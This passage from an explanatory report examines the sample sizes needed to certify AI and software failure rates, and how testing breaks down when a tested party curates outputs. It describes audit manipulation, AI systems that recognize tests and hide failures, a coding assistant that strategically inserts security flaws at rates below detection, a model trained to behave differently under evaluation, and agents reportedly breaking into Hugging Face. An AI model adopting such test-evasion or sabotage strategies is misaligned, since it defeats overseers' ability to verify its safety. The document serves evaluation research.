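The risk grows faster with more attempts if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. Here an attempt means one try at one milestone. If each failure sends the agent back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a run could begin at any of B − 3 places in B attempts, so the chance of completing the task is at most about 0.00006 × (B − 3). This bound stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation extends the limit to 185. If the agent keeps its progress, any four successes are enough, and the same record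 guarantees a chance below 1% for only 10 attempts.

Certifying an agent takes more runs if it keeps its progress between attempts than if it has to start over, and the difference grows with the number of attempts. To show that the risk is at most one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failed runs if the agent starts over each time, but about 16 million if it keeps its progress. An evaluator who doesn't know which case applies can't tell what level of risk to certify from a record of only failed runs.

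### Proving part of a program correct

A limit of one failure in a billion runs is far too low to verify by ordinary testing. The zero-failure rule requires about 3/p1 clean runs for 95% confidence. Here that is three billion runs, which would take 95 years at one run per second.

Ray and Thakkar reduce the number of clean runs required by combining testing with proof. Software divides the program's inputs into regions and tries to prove that the program behaves correctly throughout each one. The tester then samples only from the regions without a proof. If a fraction w of all inputs in use falls in these regions, the overall failure rate is w times the failure rate inside them. The limit on the failure rate inside them is therefore p1/w, and the number of clean runs required falls to 3w/p1.

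| Share of inputs without a proof | Limit on the failure rate there | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in a billion | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the unproved region's share is at most one in a billion, no runs are needed. The proof makes the remaining test easier because it allows a much higher failure rate within that region, and so a much wider margin.

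In one example, a safety monitor receives small numbers far more often than large ones. A single proof covers every input below 50, which accounts for 99.4% of the inputs in use. Each test run on the remaining inputs then provides as much information as 176 ordinary runs. But the tester must be able to draw those inputs directly, because finding each one by chance would take about 176 draws, or a million if they made up only one input in a million.

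Their program gave a narrower interval than plain sampling on 64 of 126 test programs and a wider one on the other 62. It did best when failures were rare and confined to a few regions. It handles only deterministic programs that use simple integer arithmetic, and it needs the exact distribution of inputs. A large language model doesn't meet these conditions, but some of the ordinary software around one might, such as a check on which files an agent may delete.

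### When the assumptions fail

These sample sizes assume independent trials, test inputs like those in use, and a grader that marks answers correctly.

Many test suites contain variants of the same request, which aren't independent trials. Suppose a suite has 520 prompts in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same family. The standard correction divides 520 by 1 + 24 × 0.1, which gives the equivalent of about 153 independent prompts. Kaur warns that this is only approximate and recommends modelling the families directly. Under one such model, a system with a 1% failure rate passes all 520 prompts about 8% of the time, compared with 0.5% if the prompts were independent.

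Repeated answers to one prompt cause a similar problem. The 2023 report on Anthropic's Claude 2 model described 328 prompts with five answers each and counted four prompts as failures. Kaur points out that this gives a failure rate per prompt, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, though, and readers can't calculate the failure rate per answer from the published count.

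Dependence between outcomes can distort risk estimates more when a task has several steps. Suppose an agent succeeds at every attempt in the 1% of campaigns where a hidden condition holds, such as unusually good instructions from the user, and fails at every attempt in the rest. Testing each milestone separately would show a 1% success rate. If outcomes were independent, the agent would have a 0.01% chance of passing two milestones on the first try, but its true chance is 1%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the agent's chance of success never exceeds the rate measured in the test, whatever has happened before, but the test can't verify this assumption.

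A test on unrepresentative inputs can give a distorted result, however many inputs it uses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that recognizes 95% of cats and 85% of dogs and is sold with a promise of 90% accuracy. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports 94%, and one who uses the opposite mix reports 86%. With the actual mix in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy is 90.7%. Both testers could have found this figure by weighting their results for cats and dogs, but only if they knew the actual mix and had tested enough of each animal.

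A certifier can also allow for the mismatch by widening the margin. If the test inputs and the inputs in use have a total variation distance of d, the failure rates on them can differ by up to d. If d may be as high as half a percentage point, the certifier has to set p1 at 0.5% in the test to guarantee a rate below 1% in use. For language models, d may be far too large for this to work. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench were about three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 requests from real users. Most of those users weren't attackers, so the comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent deliberate misuse.

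An unreliable grader changes the failure rate that the test measures. If it misses half of harmful answers, 299 clean results support a limit of 2% instead of 1%. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, even a perfect model passes the zero-failure rule only 5% of the time. A rule that allows some failures can correct for known grading errors, but it requires more answers. With a grader that misses 10% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, distinguishing 0.5% from 1% takes about 8,900 answers instead of 3,100. But if the rate of false flags is uncertain by half a percentage point, that uncertainty is as large as the gap between the two rates, and testing more answers won't help.

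A model that behaves differently under test breaks the link between test and use in another way, which no sample size corrects.

### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

AI companies also use margins when they test for dangerous capabilities. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines *critical capability levels*, at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches one of these levels if it can help with major cyberattacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google also sets *alert thresholds* "marginally earlier" than these levels and calls the gap a safety buffer.

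Google gives no number for the buffer. It describes the critical levels in terms of harm and doesn't tie them to test scores, and the alert thresholds may depend on expert judgment as well as test results. An outsider therefore can't calculate how far a model must be from a critical level to avoid an alert, or how often the tests would miss a model that had reached that level.

A model that reaches an alert threshold gets a closer examination, which works like the third verdict in a statistical test. According to the Future of Life Institute, which compared companies' frameworks in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

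The buffer has to cover both measurement error and any improvement in models between assessments. Suppose a critical level corresponds to 60 points on some test, the test may be wrong by 4 points, and new versions gain 1.5 points a month. With six months between assessments, a version could gain 9 points, so the alert threshold should be no higher than 60 − 4 − 9 = 47. If the rate of progress doubles, the company has to lower the threshold to 38 or test every three months. Asking more questions at each assessment reduces only the 4-point measurement error. Google says it may test more often or change its alert thresholds if faster progress makes the buffer inadequate.

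A model can become more capable in use even if the model itself doesn't change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report on practice among leading AI companies, notes that users may find better prompts and tools in the months after a release. It suggests leaving room for these improvements or giving test results an expiry date. It also mentions safety margins for cases where experts are uncertain, but gives no size for either allowance and no method for choosing one.

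Some companies have set numerical thresholds for retesting their models. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic's policy of May 2025 required full testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model, or after six months of further training. These thresholds limit how much a model can change without a new assessment, but they don't specify how far its test results must be from a dangerous level.

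### Margins in drug trials

Drug regulators face a similar choice when a company wants approval for a new drug that may be slightly less effective than an existing one but has other advantages, such as fewer side effects. Since no trial can show that two drugs are exactly equally effective, the company runs a *non-inferiority trial* to test whether the new drug is at most a fixed margin less effective than the existing one.

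The US Food and Drug Administration explained how to choose this margin in its 2016 guidance. The company first uses earlier trials to estimate how much benefit the existing drug can be relied on to provide over a placebo. Doctors and statisticians then set the margin at the largest share of that benefit that patients could acceptably lose. The company must set the margin before the trial begins. The new drug passes if the confidence interval for its disadvantage lies entirely below the margin.

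Suppose the existing drug cures 80% of patients, at least 20 percentage points more than a placebo, and doctors would accept losing half of that benefit. The margin is then 10 points. If the new drug is equally good, a trial with about 340 patients in each group has a 90% chance of showing that it is within the margin, with a 2.5% risk of passing a drug that is 10 points worse. A margin of 5 points would require about 1,350 patients per group. A margin of 20 points would require about 84, but a pass would then show only that the new drug was better than a placebo.

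Fixing the margin first prevents a company from choosing one that fits its results. Google's framework is more flexible. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that it is still far from the critical level, the response may include moving the threshold. This can be a reasonable way to correct a badly placed threshold, but it also means the next alert can come later. Kaur proposes that before running a test, developers state the smallest difference it can detect, and points out that medicine adopted such rules only after disasters such as thalidomide.

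In drug trials, doctors can discuss how much benefit to give up because earlier trials measured it. AI companies have no comparable record of how much harm follows when a model scores a few points higher on a biology test. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that companies still need better methods for deciding when a capability becomes concerning.

If each new drug is compared only with the last one approved, a series of small, acceptable losses can add up to a large one. Statisticians call this *biocreep*. The same could happen if a company compared each AI model only with the one before it. Google avoids part of this problem by comparing new versions with the last one that had a full assessment.

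### Wide and narrow margins

A wide margin makes sense when most systems are far from the limit. With a limit of 1%, a test needs about 570 answers to distinguish models that fail on 0.1% of requests from those that fail on 1%, with 5% error rates. Raising the acceptable rate to 0.9% increases the required number of answers to about 102,000. The smaller test is just as strict with models at the limit, so its wide margin disadvantages only developers, because it may reject models whose failure rates are below the limit.

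If the gap lies above the limit, the public bears the risk. A tester who wants to pass models with a 1% failure rate and reject those with a 3% rate can allow up to nine harmful answers in 530. The chance of rejecting a 1% model and the chance of passing a 3% model are then both below 5%, but a model with a 2% failure rate, twice the limit, passes nearly four times in ten. A certificate that says only "tested against a 1% limit" would make this guarantee sound much stronger than it is.

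The cost of each observation determines whether a developer can afford to test for a narrow margin. At the one cent to one dollar per agent trial mentioned earlier, 102,000 trials cost about $1,000 to $102,000, which a large developer can easily pay. Some studies use people instead. The Frontier Model Forum describes studies in which novices attempt part of a simulated attack, some with an AI model and some without, and calls them extremely resource-intensive. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without help, and the study allows a 5% chance of each type of error. Distinguishing a model that adds nothing from one that raises the success rate to 10% then takes about 600 people per group. If the model raises the rate only to 6%, the study needs more than 11,000 per group.

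A developer who can recruit only 200 people per group has to accept a gap of about ten percentage points. A pass then rules out only an effect large enough to roughly triple the novices' success rate. A stricter pass mark would reject more models that give no help.

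## When the tested party chooses what the tester sees, 2023 to 2026

The sample sizes given so far assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did not, because their software detected emissions tests and temporarily switched to a low-emission mode (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025, *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*).

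Outputs are *curated* if the tested system or its owner selects or alters them before the tester sees them. A test of curated outputs needs a gap between the observed failure rates of acceptable and unacceptable systems, as well as between their true rates. Suppose curation can lower the observed failure rate by up to c. An unacceptable system with a true rate of p1 can then show a rate of p1 − c, while an acceptable system with uncurated outputs still shows p0. The tester's margin shrinks from δ to δ − c.

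Take p0 = 1% and p1 = 5%, with both errors at 5%. The formula for inspection plans gives these numbers of trials:

| Percentage points hidden | Rate the 5% model shows | Trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 170 |
| 1 | 4% | 260 |
| 2 | 3% | 490 |
| 3 | 2% | 1,550 |
| 3.9 | 1.1% | 112,000 |
| 4 | 1% | No number is enough |

In the last row, both models produce records with exactly the same distribution, so a longer record doesn't help tell them apart. If the unacceptable model can hide more than four points, it can look better than the acceptable one.

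A tester who doesn't expect curation gets no warning of it. Suppose the tester runs 170 trials and passes models with at most four failures. A model that fails 5% of the time has about a 7% chance of passing if the tested party shows everything, and about a 75% chance if the tested party hides enough failures to lower the apparent rate to 2%.

### How few altered answers are enough

The effect of curation is easiest to calculate for fairness audits, in which a company answers an auditor's questions and usually knows who is asking. A common measure is the *demographic parity gap*, the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The company passes if the gap is within a set tolerance.

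In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) calculate how many answers a company must alter to pass an audit. Changing one answer moves the measured difference between two groups by at most 1 divided by the size of the smaller group. In an audit of 400 people split equally, two altered answers can hide a difference that exceeds the limit by one percentage point. If the smaller group has 40 people, one altered answer is enough.

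Larger audits don't necessarily make this much harder. In one of their experiments, the audit had 18,225 questions about social media posts, and the two groups' rates differed by 0.8 percentage points. Altering seven answers could hide half of that difference.

Godinot and colleagues also cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta had tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements and deleted the advertisements those searches found.

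A company that controls every answer can make c as large as it likes, unless the auditor has some way to catch it. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor with no source of information besides the company's answers can't catch a company whose altered answers pass the audit. The answers can look like those of a fair model no matter how many questions the auditor asks.

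### A second source

Their remedy is to compare the company's answers with an independent source, such as the public website that ordinary users see. The two sources rarely match perfectly. In their main example, the auditor has to guess people's gender from their first names, which works 94.2% of the time. Even an honest company's answers will therefore disagree with the second source in 5.8% of comparisons. If the company alters a share γ of the answers, the rate of disagreement becomes

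0.942γ + 0.058(1 − γ).

The auditor can now use a standard test to compare one rate with another. If the test has a 5% chance of accusing an honest company and a 95% chance of catching a dishonest one, the smallest γ it can detect is about 10% with 127 comparisons, 6% with 340 and 3% with 1,000. Companies that alter a smaller share of answers than this fall in the gap between acceptable and unacceptable.

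The detection rates that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report are less favourable. They simulated a model that predicts high incomes. The model gave women favourable predictions 24% as often as men, while the rule required at least 80%. To appear compliant, the company had to reverse 32% of the women's unfavourable predictions. The paper also gives a general formula for this minimum, but it always produces a negative number under the 80% rule, so only the experimental figure is usable. The auditor caught the company 70% of the time with 127 comparisons out of 750 queries, and every time with about 340 comparisons. The 32% counts only unfavourable predictions for women, so the company altered a smaller share of all its answers, which may explain part of the difference.

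The auditor must also measure the 5.8% independently, because a company that supplies this figure can overstate it and pass off its alterations as ordinary mismatches.

### Private knowledge and concealed questions

Auditors without a second source may still know many of the right answers. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor with correctly labelled cases who flags a company if its answers disagree with the labels too often. The check gives no protection if the company knows the labels, because it can choose answers that look both fair and accurate. If the labels are private, the check restores part of the gap between acceptable and unacceptable systems.

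It restores only part because honest models make mistakes too. In the experiments, they disagreed with the labels in roughly 10% to 20% of cases. The auditor has to tolerate that many disagreements, so a dishonest company can use some of this allowance for altered answers. Companies could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. Increasing the audit from 100 to 5,000 questions left them unable to hide any difference in only one of the four combinations of task and model shown, where the task was to recognize whether a person in a photograph is smiling. Good models rarely disagree with the labels on that task, so the auditor can set a strict limit.

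Another approach is to hide from the company which answers the auditor reads. In the protocol of Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, the company and the auditor first agree on a large set of questions, and the company commits to its answers to all of them. The auditor then reads only some of the answers, using *private information retrieval*, a cryptographic method that prevents the company from learning which ones. The company therefore has to spread its alterations over the whole set. The auditor already knows the correct output for a few check questions, so it catches the company if it reads an altered answer to one of them.

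They tried this on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. The rates for two racial groups differed by 16.4 percentage points, and the company wanted to hide half of that difference. In an ordinary audit of 1,389 questions, it had to alter 39 answers. When the protocol concealed those questions among 2,778, it reportedly had to alter 156. With 50 check questions, each with an 80% chance of going unrecognized, the probability of detection rose from 68% to 90%.

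These figures overstate the improvement, because altering 156 answers removes the whole difference and the company doesn't need to remove all of it. By a normal approximation, about 95 alterations would give it an 80% chance of passing and a 75% chance of being detected. A company willing to accept a 50% chance of passing could alter 78, with a 68% chance of detection, the same as in the ordinary audit. For the social media posts, where one group was very small, concealment raised the chance of detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

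A company can also answer honestly during the audit and replace its model afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider a company that must keep the audited answers the same. They prove that if its models are flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no choice of audit questions gives a better guarantee than random sampling. The parity gap ranges from −1 to 1, and after an audit of 10% of each group, two models that both match the audited answers can have parity gaps that differ by 1.8. Simple linear models left far less room for manipulation in experiments on the larger datasets.

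### Systems that recognize a test

In these audits, a company alters the answers. An AI system that recognizes tests could produce the same effect on its own. Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators must therefore consider a system's ability to act strategically when they interpret its test results. Their example is a coding assistant that passes 1,000 tests and then performs 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the assistant has an even chance of being misaligned, meaning here that it prefers to write code with security flaws.

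A naive safety case assumes that a misaligned assistant inserts a flaw into 1% of its work, whatever the circumstances. Such an assistant would have a clean record on 1,000 tests with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If the odds of misalignment were even before testing, a clean record would reduce them to less than 1 in 20,000.

If a misaligned assistant can tell which tasks are tests, it can behave well on every test. A clean record is then as likely from a misaligned assistant as from an aligned one, so the odds that the assistant is aligned remain even.

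Suppose instead that the assistant can't distinguish tests from real tasks, but chooses its rate of flaws to get as many as possible into real use. The best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it passes all the tests 37% of the time, and when it passes, it goes on to insert about ten flaws on average. A clean record lowers the probability of misalignment from 50% to about 27%, a much smaller drop than in the naive case.

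A strategic system can therefore choose a failure rate inside the gap. By the zero-failure rule, 1,000 clean tests reliably exclude only failure rates above about 0.3%, and this assistant's best rate is a third of that. With 10,000 tests, its best rate would be about 1 in 10,000. The assistant would still pass 37% of the time, but would insert only about one flaw afterwards. In this model, extra tests reduce the harm without making the assistant easier to catch.

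Even that benefit can disappear if some real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real. If such signs are common enough, the assistant's best strategy is to insert flaws only when it sees a sign, so it never fails a test, no matter how many the company runs.

Kovařík and colleagues present these as simplified models, and the numbers don't estimate how likely misalignment is. They also discuss opposing views. Some people expect that developers will always be able to make tests that look like real use, or that a model's internals will reveal scheming. Others expect testing to become useless for superintelligent systems, but Kovařík and colleagues consider the evidence for that view "far from conclusive".

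### Identical behaviour under evaluation

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that under three premises, no test of behaviour can tell an aligned system from certain others:

- the tester observes behaviour in only finitely many situations;
- systems can respond to signs that they are under evaluation;
- two systems exist that behave identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere.

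The result depends on the third premise, because two such systems produce indistinguishable test records. The first two premises help explain how such a pair could exist. The theorem doesn't show that developers are likely to produce such a pair, and Santos-Grueiro describes it as a conditional result. He does show that ordinary training can produce a system of this kind. He trained a small Llama model to comply when a prompt contains explicit signs of evaluation and to behave differently when it doesn't.

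A second result is more useful to a tester because it limits c. The total variation distance between a system's behaviour in tests and in use is at most √(2I), where I measures how much the system's inputs reveal about whether it is being tested. Guaranteeing that c is at most three percentage points requires I to be at most 0.00045 (in units based on natural logarithms). If the only clue is a yes-or-no signal that is equally reliable in tests and in use, a system relying on it must be able to guess correctly whether it is being tested no more than about 51.5% of the time.

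Very weak clues can therefore defeat a test. Suppose some feature appears in 5% of real requests and 1% of test requests, and a model fails exactly when the feature is present. Its failure rate is 5% in use and 1% under test, which closes the whole gap in the example at the start of this section. Yet guessing from this feature whether a request was a test would be right only 52% of the time.

### Help from an untrusted party

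An untrusted party can also reduce the resources that testing requires, provided that the tester has independent samples to check that party's claims. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) studies a tester who wants a rule for labelling data. The rule's error rate may exceed that of the best rule in some class by at most ε.

The helper sends a proposed rule and a complete description of the data. The tester then draws samples from the real data and checks whether any rule in the class would have a noticeably different error rate on the real data than on the described data. If so, the tester rejects the helper's claim. Otherwise, the tester uses the description to calculate whether the proposed rule is close to the best. A dishonest helper can cause a rejection but has little chance of getting a bad rule accepted.

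For rules that output "yes" inside any of k intervals on a line and "no" elsewhere, the tester needs about √k/ε² samples. Standard methods of learning the rule without help use about k/ε². With k = 10,000 and ε = 5%, these are 40,000 and 4 million samples, ignoring constants. The helper slows the growth in samples as the class of rules gets more complicated, but not as ε gets smaller. An earlier lower bound shows that this kind of verification needs at least about √d/ε² samples, where d measures the complexity of the class. The tester therefore can't reduce ε to zero with a finite number of samples, even with an all-knowing helper.

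This method requires the helper to respond to each tester. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes a method in which a developer publishes a result once, with a certificate that any user can check on their own data. The paper covers algorithms that use the answers to k questions about the data, where each question may depend on earlier answers. Running such an algorithm reliably takes about √k/τ² samples, where τ is the permitted error in each answer. The answers listed in the certificate determine all the questions, so a user can check every answer on one set of about (log k)/τ² samples. For a million questions and τ = 1%, this takes about 140,000 samples instead of 10 million, again ignoring constants. The user still has to repeat the algorithm's calculations, and the answers need only be correct to within τ.

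Both methods depend on samples that the untrusted party can't choose. They also assume that the rule is fixed and that the tester can apply it independently. If a company runs the model on its own servers, the answers it gives the tester may again differ from those it gives other users.

### Wider margins, internal access and independent data

If the tester knows a limit on c, a wider margin can allow for curation as it does for unrepresentative test inputs. With c at three percentage points, 170 trials are still enough if the tester raises p1 from 5% to 8%, but the certificate then no longer rules out failure rates between 5% and 8%.

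This works less well if a system hides a share of its failures instead of a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose it recognizes 80% of the tests it would otherwise fail, and behaves well on those. A 5% failure rate then looks like 1%, and an 8% rate looks like 1.6%. Even a system that always fails in use would show a failure rate of only 1% if it recognized 99% of the tests, so no margin is wide enough when p0 = 1%.

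Access to a model's internals can help the tester by providing more to compare. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained detectors on 1,500 small models whose developers sometimes reported the model's response to a different input. They scored each detector by how often it ranked a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Detectors that saw only the model's yes-or-no predictions stayed at about 0.50, however many queries they had. Access to the model's numerical score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer another 0.05.

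The resulting average of about 0.69 is well short of reliable detection, but there is again a difference to detect. Access to the model's internals mattered less when the company answered honestly. In that case, more queries and a larger detector improved estimates of the model's parity gap much more than access did.

Goyal and colleagues also trained lie detectors on the internals of four large language models. The detectors scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had been trained on, but averaged 0.67 on new kinds. If the detector's scores follow normal curves of equal width, a score of 0.99 means catching about 95% of lies while wrongly flagging 5% of honest replies. At the same rate of false flags, a detector scoring 0.67 catches about 15% of lies. Combining scores from 28 independent replies would bring both error rates back to 5%, but only when the system lies in either all of the replies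 or none of them. On one new kind of lie, detectors for two of the models did no better than chance.

Companies also restrict this kind of access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues note that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

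Independent data is the most direct remedy when a company curates what the tester sees, because the company can't alter records it doesn't control. It works less well against a system that recognizes tests, since an independent tester's questions may still look like a test. Records of real use avoid this problem because they contain the behaviour that the certificate is about. But they exist only once people are using the system, so they can support renewing or withdrawing a certificate but not issuing the first one.
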